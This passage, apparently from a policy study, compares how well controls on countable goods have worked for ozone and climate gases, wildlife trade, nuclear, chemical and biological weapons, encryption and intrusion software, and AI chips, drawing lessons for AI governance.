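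HFCs also allow a rough comparison of two instruments for one gas, as tankers did for oil. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 covered HFC emissions but counted them in one total with carbon dioxide and four other kinds of gas. A developed country could meet its target without touching HFCs, and developing countries had no targets. The Secretariat argues that limits on production and consumption suit HFCs better than the climate regime's control of emissions, because substitutes existed for many uses. The Secretariat has an interest in this view because it runs the regime that uses such limits, but the growth of HFCs under Kyoto is consistent with its argument. The effect of the instrument is harder to isolate here than for tankers, because Kigali also covered more countries, drew on the Fund and followed twenty more years of research on substitutes.

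### HFC-23, a gas that nobody sets out to make

The same amendment has worked much less well for HFC-23. Factories produce this gas unintentionally when they make HCFC-22, a refrigerant and a raw material for plastics, and are supposed to destroy it as far as practicable. The Scientific Assessment Panel, the Protocol's scientific advisory body, found that 2023 emissions exceeded reported emissions by 11,400 to 12,800 tonnes, a gap that other known sources could not explain. In the Inside Climate News article *A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels*, scientists put actual emissions at five times what countries had reported.

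A cap on consumption does not help control HFC-23 emissions, because most of the HFC-23 that escapes is never sold. The rule depends on an operator running a destruction unit every day, even though this costs money and nobody is watching. A ship's engineer faces the same choice about whether to run the oily-water separator. The Protocol's exemption for feedstock leaves a similar gap. Feedstock is exempt because the factory is supposed to use all of it up, but *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product* argues that these permitted processes are a growing source of unreported CFCs.

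At their November 2026 meeting, the parties responded by encouraging countries to share atmospheric data voluntarily and asking the panel for more analysis. They failed to agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations, or on better licensing and measures against illegal trade. Eight years after the CFC-11 discovery, it would still be hard to locate a factory violating the controls in much of the world.

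### Why carbon dioxide is different

Countries have been trying to limit carbon dioxide for longer than HFCs, yet fossil emissions of it rose by about 75% between 1990 and 2024. The usual explanation is that billions of people emit it from cars, boilers and power stations. Billions of people also used CFCs, which negotiators controlled by regulating the producers, and they could try the same with fossil fuels. A few dozen companies and state enterprises extract most of the world's coal, oil and gas, and customs officers can count tankers of oil as easily as drums of coolant. A treaty could define fuel consumption as production plus imports minus exports, and energy statisticians already calculate something very similar.

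A control point exists for fossil fuels, but the main obstacle to using it is how heavily producers and consumers depend on them. CFCs were one product among many for the companies that made them, and those companies could sell the replacements. Oil companies have much less to fall back on, and some governments depend on oil for most of their revenue. Renewable energy has become cheap, but so far it has mostly met new demand, and replacing existing cars, furnaces and power stations is a far larger task than changing a coolant.

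Trade measures would also be harder to use. Parties to the Montreal Protocol could ban imports of a short list of chemicals and appliances from non-parties. Fossil energy goes into making almost everything, so a comparable ban would cover most of world trade and badly hurt the countries imposing it.

The contrast with HFCs therefore supports the weak claim about fit and counts against a simple version of the strong one. Fossil fuels are physical, countable and controlled by fairly few actors, yet states have not agreed to cap them. Nobody has tried a global cap, so we cannot conclude that one would fail. The comparison does show that cheap substitutes influence whether states will adopt a strict instrument.

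### CITES and the trade in wildlife

CITES also works from a list and relies on trade controls. It covers more than 40,000 species, most of them plants. It bans international commercial trade in the most endangered, which are listed in Appendix I. Most of the others are in Appendix II and can be traded only if the exporting country issues a permit, after its scientists find that the trade will not harm the species' survival. Parties can move a species between the appendices by a two-thirds vote, and the change normally takes effect 90 days later, without ratification. Unlike an adjustment to the Montreal Protocol, the change does not bind a state that enters a reservation.

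Harold Jacobson and Edith Brown Weiss compared CITES and the ozone treaty in *Engaging Countries* (1998), a study of five environmental agreements in eight countries and the European Union. Like Mitchell, they argue that an activity is easier to regulate when fewer actors take part in it, as is the case for the ozone treaty. Under CITES, customs officers also have to identify the goods being traded. Traders can use a permit for a captive-bred snake to ship one caught in the wild, because the two look the same.

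CITES trade bans have an uneven record. CITES banned commercial trade in rhino horn in 1977, but the number of black rhinos fell from about 65,000 in 1970 to fewer than 2,500 in the mid-1990s. It has since more than doubled, mainly because of armed protection and the relocation of animals to safer reserves. A ban on the international ivory trade took effect in 1990, after Africa's elephant population had roughly halved in a decade. Ivory prices dropped and poaching declined in several countries, but poaching rose steeply again after about 2008. Researchers still disagree about whether a legal sale of stockpiled ivory in 2008 contributed to the rise. A survey of savanna elephants found that their numbers fell by about 30% between 2007 and 2014. Because CITES does not regulate domestic trade, people could legally buy ivory inside China until the country closed that market at the end of 2017.

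Several crocodile species that hunters had nearly wiped out recovered as ranches and farms supplied tanneries with legal skins, each with a numbered tag. These skins gave the leather industry an acceptable substitute. This approach is less promising for rhino horn because some buyers want the wild product and pay more for it as it becomes rarer.

The overall effect of CITES is hard to measure. States usually list a species because it is already declining, so a simple comparison of listed and unlisted species would make the treaty look harmful even if it helped. Slow listing limits the treaty's effect. Frank and Wilcove reported in *Science* in 2019 that 28% of the 958 species identified as threatened by trade on the IUCN Red List had no CITES protection.

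Farming, logging and construction are the largest threat to wildlife on land, and even perfect enforcement of CITES would not stop them, because a farmer who clears a forest needs no CITES permit. Negotiators chose to control trade because states could agree to police their borders more easily than to let outsiders influence how they use their land. CITES therefore fits what states would accept fairly well, but it covers only some of the threats to wildlife.

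### How the cases compare on the six conditions

The table applies the six conditions from the theory of fit to four cases. The CFC case, in the first column, helped to suggest those conditions, so it illustrates them, and only the other three cases test them.

| Condition | CFCs | HFCs | Fossil fuels | Wildlife in trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The harm needs the thing | Mostly, after parties added other chemicals | Yes, for their share of warming | Yes, for most carbon dioxide | Partly, since habitat loss does not |
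| Few make or move it | Yes, until illegal plants appeared | Yes | Few extract it, billions burn it | No |
| Others can count or detect it | Yes, but slow to locate | Yes, except HFC-23 | Yes | Poorly |
| Nobody can copy it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly, though people breed some species |
| Lawful users have substitutes | Yes, for most uses | For many uses | For some uses, at large cost | For some products |
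| The amount needed for harm stays stable | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The last entry for wildlife reflects the size of the remaining population. Poachers who kill 100 rhinos do little damage to a population of 50,000 but could eliminate a population of 200. A quota that was safe when officials set it becomes dangerous if the population declines for any other reason.

Counting how many conditions each case meets would be misleading. Fossil fuels meet most of them but have the weakest controls, so the condition on substitutes evidently matters more than some of the others. The crocodile case within CITES supports the same conclusion. With so few cases, though, the pattern could also reflect the power of the industries involved.

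### Was the ozone problem simply easy?

A sceptic could still argue that the Montreal Protocol succeeded because almost any treaty would have. The American government's own figures support this view. In 1988 the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and yield benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even acting alone, the United States would have gained well over $1 trillion, so the problem was hardly malign for the largest economy.

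Lundberg and colleagues find that countries' consumption was on average below their limits for most of the phase-out, and that developing countries often began cutting before their schedules started. The limits may therefore not have been what restrained consumption. They also note a lack of rigorous econometric research on the treaty's effects, so its reputation rests largely on the fall in production and on the judgement of people who know its history.

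The objection is weaker for countries that had less to gain. Britain, France, Japan and the Soviet Union, all major producers, resisted strict controls in the 1980s. China and India expected refrigeration to grow rapidly and had little reason of their own to pay more for coolants. They joined after the parties had created the Fund, and the trade measures raised the cost of staying out. By the test that Mitchell and colleagues propose, reluctant states that change course are better evidence of a treaty's effect than keen ones. Early cuts are also ambiguous evidence, because a company that knows a ban is coming has good reason to change its equipment in advance.

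The regime itself created some of the conditions that made the problem easy. Adjustments let states start with a cut that industry could manage and tighten it as substitutes improved, and the promise of tighter limits encouraged companies to develop those substitutes. But the small number of producers and the replaceable uses were there from the start, and without them these instruments would probably have achieved much less. A regime modeled on the ozone regime, as some have proposed for AI, could copy the adjustments and the fund, but it would still need an equivalent of the owners of two dozen factories who could sell something else instead.

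## Case histories of nuclear, chemical, biological and software controls

Weapons are meant to cause harm, so a government with a secret weapons programme has more reason than a CFC manufacturer to hide its work and to look for a second route if inspectors block the first. Security regimes are therefore a harder test of controls on physical things than environmental regimes are. Nuclear weapons need a scarce material, chemical weapons need ingredients that may be rare or very common, biological weapons need organisms that grow, and software needs no special material. If scarcity makes control possible, control should weaken in that order.

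### Counting nuclear material

A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are hard to make. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and raising that share (enrichment) usually takes thousands of centrifuges. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a reprocessing plant has to separate it from intensely radioactive spent fuel. Under the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material.

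The core of safeguards is material accountancy, which works much like a stock-take in a warehouse. For each part of a plant, over a set period,

MUF = PB + X − Y − PE

where PB is the measured stock at the beginning, X is what came in, Y is what went out and PE is the measured stock at the end. MUF is "material unaccounted for". If a plant starts with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 500 and ships 600, it should have 200 left. If inspectors find 195, the MUF is 5 kg.

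Inspectors use the significant quantity to judge whether an amount of nuclear material matters. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines it as roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. It is 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), and 75 kg of uranium-235 for less enriched uranium. Inspectors try to check each plant thoroughly enough to conclude that nobody has diverted one significant quantity.

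Inspectors also need to detect a diversion in time. The glossary estimates how long a well-prepared state would need to turn each material into metal parts for a weapon: 7–10 days for metal, one to three weeks for pure compounds, one to three months for material in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. The traditional timeliness goals, which loosely follow these figures, are to detect a diversion within a month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. A month is longer than the conversion time for plutonium metal, so a state with everything else ready could finish the parts before anyone noticed the loss.

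Accountancy is also imprecise at very large plants. If a reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. A state could divert a little plutonium at a time and hide the loss in the measurement error. Inspectors therefore add seals, cameras and more frequent stock-takes. They also watch for cruder tricks listed in the glossary, such as borrowing material from another plant for the day of an inspection or replacing fuel assemblies with dummies.

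The Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium, and in 1995 two analysts at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American campaign group, argued that the IAEA should cut its significant quantities to about an eighth. Better design reduces the amount a weapon needs, but there is a physical minimum, so the sixth condition, that the amount needed for harm stays stable, holds fairly well here.

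### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq had joined the NPT and had a safeguards agreement, but it ran a secret nuclear weapons programme for about a decade without inspectors finding it. Baute (2004), in *Timeline IRAQ*, attributes this to the design of the system. Governments had assumed that members of the treaty would keep their promises, so inspectors checked only the materials and plants that a state declared. Baute, who directed the IAEA's Iraq office, writes that much of the secret work took place in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, a research centre that also had declared ones.

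Part of Iraq's programme enriched uranium with calutrons, huge electromagnetic machines that the United States had used in the 1940s and that most experts considered obsolete. Export controls on centrifuge parts could do little to stop this. According to an IAEA account of the first inspections after the 1991 Gulf War, there had been press speculation about secret work but no hard information, and national governments held what little more there was.

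The Security Council then gave inspectors access to any site, person or document in Iraq. Even so, they took until early 1994 to destroy or remove the prohibited items, a job the Council had expected to take 45 days. They wiped surfaces with cloths and analysed the particles they picked up, which can reveal enrichment long after someone has cleaned a building. Iraq handed over many of its documents only in August 1995, after the general who had supervised the weapons programmes left the country.

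Two other countries added to the pressure for reform, according to PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*. South Africa revealed in 1993 that it had built nuclear weapons. SIPRI (2023) counts seven devices, which the government had secretly dismantled by 1991. In 1992, samples from North Korea suggested that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. Inspectors found this discrepancy by routinely measuring declared material, but North Korea later left the treaty and tested a weapon in 2006.

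In 1993 the IAEA began Programme 93+2, a review of how to check that a state's declarations were complete as well as correct. Some measures needed new legal authority, and in 1997 the agency's board approved a model Additional Protocol to provide it. A state that accepts the protocol also reports on activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit places that the state has not declared as nuclear, often at 24 hours' notice, and take environmental samples. A state must have both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol before the IAEA will conclude that all of its nuclear material is in peaceful use.

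The protocol extended controls from declared material to a state's whole nuclear programme. Young recommends this kind of revision when a regime no longer fits its problem, but this one took six years and binds only the states that accept it.

### What inspectors could account for in Iran

Iran applied an Additional Protocol provisionally for some years but stopped in February 2021. In June 2022 it removed the surveillance equipment that the IAEA had installed under the 2015 nuclear deal. The IAEA (2025) reported that it had lost track of Iran's production and stock of centrifuges and would not be able to recover the missing information. But inspectors continued to visit the enrichment plants and measure the uranium.

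IAEA inspectors measured Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium very well. According to the agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% on 13 June 2025, the day Israel began to bomb its nuclear sites. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this and estimated the rest. One significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235, which at 60% enrichment takes 25 / 0.6 = 41.7 kg of uranium, so the stock was enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. The unverified 8 kg contained at most 4.8 kg of uranium-235, about a fifth of a significant quantity.

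The inspectors left Iran that month, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. A new agreement on inspections in September lasted until November, when Iran terminated it. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. By June 2026 the position was roughly this:

| Item | What the IAEA knew | What it did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium enriched to up to 60% | 440.9 kg in June 2025 | How much survived, and where it all was |
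| All enriched uranium | An estimated 9,875 kg in June 2025 | Its current size, composition and location |
| Centrifuges | Output and stock before monitoring ended | How many Iran had, or whether it was making more |
| New enrichment plant at Isfahan | Iran had declared it on 12 June 2025 | Its exact location and whether it held nuclear material |
| Bushehr power station | Inspectors visited on 1–3 June 2026 | Little, as of that visit |

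Inspectors reached only one of Iran's 22 declared nuclear facilities, Bushehr, in that reporting period. Satellite images had shown regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored its more highly enriched uranium, but such images cannot show what vehicles are carrying. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, reports that the agency believed more than 200 kg of the uranium enriched to 60% remained at one site.

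Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential IAEA report of 13 November, when the agency still did not know where the Isfahan plant was. Inspectors had planned to visit it on the day the bombing started. Nobody had verified the 60% uranium for 17 months by the time of the report. According to the glossary, a prepared state would be expected to convert uranium in that form in one to three weeks.

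The response was also slow. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations on 12 June 2025, over uranium traces at undeclared sites, but did not report this to the Security Council until September 2026. The UK Government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), a joint statement with the United States, France and Germany, says the board had postponed this mandatory step to give Iran more time. The board voted 23 to 3 to make the report. Russia and China, which can both veto action in the Council, were among the three against.

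Iran argued in February 2026 that the attacks had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The IAEA replied that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. Whoever is right, uranium was as scarce and countable in 2026 as before the war, but inspectors could not reach Iran's stock to count it.

### Chemical weapons: a list and a purpose

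The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers chemicals ranging from those with almost no use outside war to those essential to ordinary industry. It sorts the ones that most need monitoring into three schedules.

| Schedule | Typical chemicals | Peaceful use | Main rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | Very little | A state may hold at most one tonne in total, for research, medicine or protection |
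| 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas and some inks | Some, on a modest scale | Plants declare their activities above set amounts and accept inspection |
| 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Large-scale industry | Plants declare production above 30 tonnes a year and may face inspection above 200 |

The schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention guide inspections, but the ban covers many more chemicals. Article II defines any toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity are consistent with that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. Chlorine is legal at a waterworks but becomes a chemical weapon when a soldier packs it into a bomb. Because the definition does not depend on a list, a state cannot escape the ban by inventing a new poison.

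The Chemical Weapons Convention has one rule that covers scheduled chemicals and another that depends on intent. Material control fits only the first, because inspectors can count chemicals but cannot measure intent. The two rules have quite different records.

The destruction of chemical weapons has gone well where states declared their stocks. Eight states declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verified their destruction. Russia finished in 2017. The United States finished in July 2023, eleven years after the extended deadline, largely because burning or neutralising old munitions near American towns was expensive and unpopular. This is one of the largest verified acts of disarmament in history, though it covers only declared stocks.

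Syria shows the limits of inspecting and destroying chemical stocks. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to respond with force. Russia and the United States agreed on a plan, and other countries removed and destroyed about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals within roughly a year. Investigators later found that Syrian forces had used chlorine in several attacks from 2014 onwards. Inspectors could not have removed Syria's chlorine, because the country needed it to treat water, the Convention's schedules do not list it, and the world makes tens of millions of tonnes of it a year.

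Chlorine also made the attacks harder to prove, since it disperses quickly and leaves few distinctive traces. The OPCW took until January 2023 to attribute the April 2018 attack on Douma, which killed 43 people, to the Syrian air force. Investigators also attributed a 2017 sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun to the Syrian government, which suggests that its 2013 declaration was incomplete. Inspectors in Iraq also had difficulty with undeclared material.

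Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents in secret, and a former insider described them publicly in the 1990s, but states left them off the schedules. They did so partly because a schedule has to describe the chemicals it covers, and the description can help someone make them. After the attempted murder of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England in March 2018, the parties to the Convention added several families of these agents in November 2019. It was their first change to the schedules, and it took effect in June 2020.

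Two months later someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The OPCW found a nerve agent that was similar in structure to the newly listed ones but was not itself on the list. Its use was still illegal under the general purpose criterion, though the criterion did not prevent the poisoning or lead to anyone's punishment.

### Biological weapons: material that grows

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention restricts biological agents only by purpose. Its parties may not develop or keep agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The convention has no schedules of controlled agents and no inspectorate.

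Material accountancy works badly for living organisms because the quantity on hand is poor evidence of whether any has been removed. A bacterium that divides every 30 minutes can produce about a billion descendants in 15 hours (2^30, under ideal conditions). Someone can take a smear from a culture without measurably reducing it, and a facility that has lost half its stock can regrow it overnight. The physical ending inventory (PE in the accounting formula) can therefore match the books even though material has left the building. The 8 kg threshold for plutonium has no meaningful biological equivalent, because one viable sample can be grown into any amount.

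The equipment is also hard to judge, because a fermenter that makes vaccine can also grow anthrax, and its operator can sterilise it in hours. After signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union took advantage of this by building an enormous secret weapons programme in institutes that also did civilian work. The programme's existence became widely accepted only after scientists defected and President Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

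Smallpox is a partial exception, since only two laboratories officially hold the virus, one in the United States and one in Russia. But in 2017 Canadian researchers announced that they had assembled horsepox, a close relative, from mail-order DNA fragments at a cost of about $100,000. Because the smallpox genome is public, people with enough skill could now make the virus without a guarded sample. Even the scarcest pathogens are therefore becoming easier to copy.

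Accountancy can still help if inspectors count something other than the organism. In the 1990s, UN inspectors learned that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrients on which laboratories culture bacteria. Its hospitals could have used only a tiny part of this, and Iraq could not explain what had happened to some 17 tonnes. In July 1995 it admitted to having had an offensive biological programme. The discovery depended on foreign suppliers' records and on powers that no ordinary treaty gives inspectors, so it would be hard to repeat, especially in a country with a large pharmaceutical industry.

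From 1995 to 2001, states negotiated a protocol to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. It would have required declarations from certain laboratories and plants, routine visits, and investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials argued that it would not catch a determined cheat, and that visits would expose the secrets of drug companies and of American biodefence work. European governments thought inspectors could protect those secrets by limiting what they looked at, as chemical weapons inspectors already did.

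The objection about cheats concerns fit and the one about secrets concerns the harm visits might do, but the two are hard to separate because the same visits would have looked more worthwhile if they could have detected more. Other states also had difficulties with the text. Several developing countries wanted an end to export controls on biological equipment in return for accepting it, which Western governments refused, so the draft might have failed even without the American decision.

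The current talks are more modest. In 2022 the parties set up a working group on strengthening the treaty. The group decides by consensus, and no part of its draft is binding unless the group agrees on the whole text. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that most delegations support the direction of the draft but that Iran and Russia have objected. By the end of the August session, 93.5% of the text had at least provisional agreement, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

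The draft would create one mechanism to review developments in science and another to support international cooperation. Its verification provisions mostly set out topics for later discussions, so inspections would not begin soon even if states adopted the whole draft. The final session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027. An Italian ambassador warned in August that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding".

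Despite this, biological weapons have not spread as widely as many people feared. CBW Events credits the Convention with a major part in that. Another explanation is that armies have seldom wanted weapons that act slowly, depend on the weather and may infect their own side. The Convention may have strengthened this existing reluctance, but the absence of known attacks cannot show by how much.

### Encryption and the limits of export control

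Encryption software scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. In the early 1990s the United States classed it as a munition. Its intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign communications, so companies could generally export mass-market products only if their keys were short, typically 40 bits.

Each extra bit of key length doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possibilities, and a computer that tests 100 million a second can try them all in about three hours. A 128-bit key would take the same machine 2^88 times as long. The controls set a limit on key length, but the protection a given length provided fell as computers got faster. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. By then foreign customers had good reason to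 refuse American products with 40-bit keys.

Knowledge of strong encryption had also spread abroad. Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released an encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon appeared in other countries. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and brought no charges. The export rules covered the program on a disk but not the same code on paper, so its supporters printed the code in books, shipped the books legally and scanned the pages in Europe. Courts began to consider whether source code was protected speech. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

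The US government relaxed its export controls on encryption in stages. In 1996 it moved most encryption from the munitions list to the civilian one and raised the permitted key lengths. But in 1998 it persuaded the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement to keep controls on mass-market software with keys longer than 64 bits. In January 2000 it allowed companies to export products with keys of almost any length after a technical review, and lifted most restrictions on exporting publicly available source code. Some controls remain, mainly on specialised products and certain destinations.

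While the controls lasted, the few American companies that made most of the world's popular software sold weakened versions abroad, because they could not ignore the law as a lone programmer might. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could still force many websites to use the short keys of the 1990s, because nobody had removed the old option. So a rule can affect the products of a few large firms for years even if it cannot stop the underlying knowledge from spreading.

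### The 2013 controls on intrusion software

Intrusion software breaks into phones and computers, for example to read messages or switch on a microphone. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, activists found that European companies had sold such tools to governments that used them against dissidents. In 2013 the Wassenaar members added intrusion software to their export control list.

The drafters tried to avoid the mistakes of the encryption controls. The new entry covered the systems that create, deliver and operate intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself, since a victim might carry it across a border on an infected phone. But the wording described the work of security researchers about as well as that of spyware vendors, because a researcher who finds a flaw in a program often writes code to exploit it and sends that code to the manufacturer so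 that it can fix the flaw.

When the United States published draft rules in May 2015, it received more than 260 comments, most of them critical. Google expected to need thousands or even tens of thousands of export licences. The government withdrew the draft and went back to Wassenaar, where members agreed in December 2017 to exempt vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response. American rules took effect only in March 2022, more than eight years after the original decision.

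Each member decides which licences to grant, and results have varied. Italy gave Hacking Team a broad export licence, then revoked it in 2016 after leaked emails revealed the company's customers. In 2023, German prosecutors charged former managers of FinFisher with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence. Israel, home of the best-known vendor, NSO Group, is not a member. Its defence ministry approved NSO's exports under its own rules, and researchers found the company's spyware on the phones of journalists and activists in many countries.

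Commercial spyware is harder to copy than most software. Manufacturers keep fixing the flaws it exploits, so customers need a steady supply of new ones, along with servers and support. Governments can therefore act against the few companies that provide these. In 2021 the United States restricted American suppliers from selling to NSO, which added to the company's financial trouble.

Export licensing does not stop people from copying a software exploit once it has leaked. In April 2017 a group published hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency. Within a month, hackers whom the United States and Britain later linked to North Korea had built one of the tools into WannaCry, which infected about 200,000 computers.

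### Military interest and great-power support

Control does weaken from nuclear material to software, but the cases also differ in what powerful states wanted.

| Case | Scarce material? | What the major powers wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Yes | To keep their own weapons and stop others from getting them | Regular inspection where states allow it |
| Chemical | For nerve agents, largely; for chlorine, no | Mostly to give up weapons they no longer valued | Verified destruction of declared stocks; later use in Syria |
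| Biological | No | To renounce the weapons, though the Soviet Union kept a programme | No inspection, little known use |
| Encryption | No | The United States wanted controls; its industry did not | Mostly relaxed by 2000 |
| Intrusion software | No | To buy it, and to restrict some other buyers | Narrower rules and uneven licensing |

Military interest explains some of these results better than scarcity does. Gas achieves little against troops with masks and protective suits, which made chemical weapons easier for large armies to give up. President Nixon ended the American biological programme in 1969, partly because his advisers saw little military need for it. In the nuclear regime, the five recognised nuclear powers accept safeguards only on facilities they choose. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* notes that their agreements let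 them withdraw material. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, accept safeguards on particular items. Plutonium is as easy to count in France as in Japan, so its physical properties cannot explain why inspectors count all of Japan's but only some of France's.

Nuclear inspection is the strongest of the four, but it should be the weakest if states simply refused to control what they valued. Defenders of that explanation can reply that governments want tight controls on valuable weapons in other countries' hands. This is probably true, but the explanation then predicts weak controls on valued weapons for some states and strong ones for others. Unless its defenders can identify those states in advance, it is as circular as a loose theory of fit.

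The case that great-power support matters is stronger. Washington and Moscow wrote much of the NPT together and later arranged the removal of Syria's chemicals. The UN body that attributed responsibility for chemical attacks in Syria ended after Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017. When the Security Council voted in September 2025 on extending sanctions relief for Iran, Russia and China were on one side and the United States, Britain and France on the other, according to the UN record. Inspectors had much better access to Iran's nuclear programme while all five supported the 2015 deal, and that access began to deteriorate after the United States left the deal in 2018.

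Encryption is a difficult case for this view because the United States, the most powerful state in the world, wanted the controls and enforced them for years, but still had to give most of them up. This suggests that support from one great power is not enough where anyone can copy the technology and foreign firms can make their own. The case does not isolate those two factors, though, because the US software industry also opposed the controls, and banks and online shops had no substitute for strong encryption.

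Syria offers a closer comparison than any of the contrasts between regimes, because the government, its ally and the treaty were the same for both weapons. The government gave up most of its nerve-agent programme but kept using chlorine, which fits the idea that scarcity makes control easier. Expected punishment may also explain part of the difference. The United States bombed a Syrian air base after the sarin attack of 2017 but had not done so after earlier chlorine attacks.

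Historians have reason to doubt that anyone designed the nuclear regime to fit its problem. Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, argues that states adopted the instruments they were willing to accept, even when others would have been harder to evade. She adds that most proliferation crises centered on disagreements about where peaceful use ends, so both negotiation and physics determined the limit that safeguards enforce. Analysts who take the IAEA as a model for governing AI can easily miss this.

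But the controls states will accept may depend on what they cover. Relatively few plants enrich uranium or separate plutonium, and inspecting them costs other industries almost nothing. Vaccine plants and breweries use fermenters, and every web browser uses encryption. Rules on either affect many lawful users, who then lobby against them, as the drug companies did before 2001 and the software companies did twice. The apparently weak political support for biological and software controls is therefore probably due partly to how widely people use the things those controls would cover.

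## The record of controls on AI chips and on access to models

Frontier AI depends on chips, which are scarce manufactured goods, and on weights, which anyone with the file can copy. Controlling chips is therefore more like controlling plutonium, while controlling weights is more like controlling encryption software. The United States has restricted exports of AI chips since 2022, and in June 2026 a Commerce Department order took two leading models offline worldwide for 18 days.

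### Few makers at every stage

Several companies work on an AI chip before it reaches a data centre. One designs the circuits, and a foundry prints them on silicon with lithography machines. The finished processor is then joined to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply data fast enough to keep the processor from sitting idle. The figures below are for 2024 and 2025.

| Stage | Main companies | Concentration |
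|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, followed by AMD, Google and others | Nvidia had roughly 80% or more of sales by most estimates |
| Fabrication | TSMC, in Taiwan | Nearly all leading AI chips designed outside China |
| Lithography | ASML, in the Netherlands | The only seller of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, with 44 sold in 2024 |
| HBM | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, Micron in the United States | Nearly all of world supply |

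Large data centres are also concentrated in a few countries. Pilz and colleagues, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), studied about 500 of the largest AI computing clusters and found about 75% of their computing power in the United States and 15% in China. These shares are rough because the data covered only a tenth to a fifth of the world total.

Fewer companies make AI chips than the two dozen or so that made CFCs, so chips are easier to control in that respect. Nobody can copy a chip without a factory that costs tens of billions of dollars. Detection is harder, because a distant sensor may pick up a large data centre but not a single chip in a suitcase. Lawful users have no substitute for the chips, so a government that restricts them has to separate acceptable buyers from unacceptable ones. Algorithmic progress also keeps reducing the number of chips a given capability requires.

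The EUV machine may be the best control point in the chain. ASML makes a few dozen a year, each about the size of a bus, and customers depend on its engineers to keep the machines running. The Dutch government has never licensed one for export to China. In December 2025, press reports described a Chinese prototype that had not yet produced working chips.

### Four years of chip export controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued its first rule on AI chips in October 2022. The rule covered advanced chips, the computers that contain them and the equipment for making them (Bureau of Industry and Security 2023). It applied to chips that exceeded limits on both processing speed and how fast a chip exchanges data with others. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the H800, which had slower connections than its standard chip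 and fell just below the connection limit. BIS dropped that limit when it revised the rule a year later, and Nvidia designed a slower chip, the H20, that fell just below the revised rule's limit.

BIS measures speed by total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each operation

Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. The H20's is about 2,400.

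In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added some high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment to the controls. Policy then changed direction several times. According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the Trump administration halted H20 sales to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. After a summit with President Xi later that year, President Trump said he would also allow sales of the much faster H200.

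The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. For chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, the bureau now judges applications to export to China case by case instead of presuming refusal. The exporter must certify that American customers will not wait longer as a result. An independent American laboratory must test the chips, and shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.

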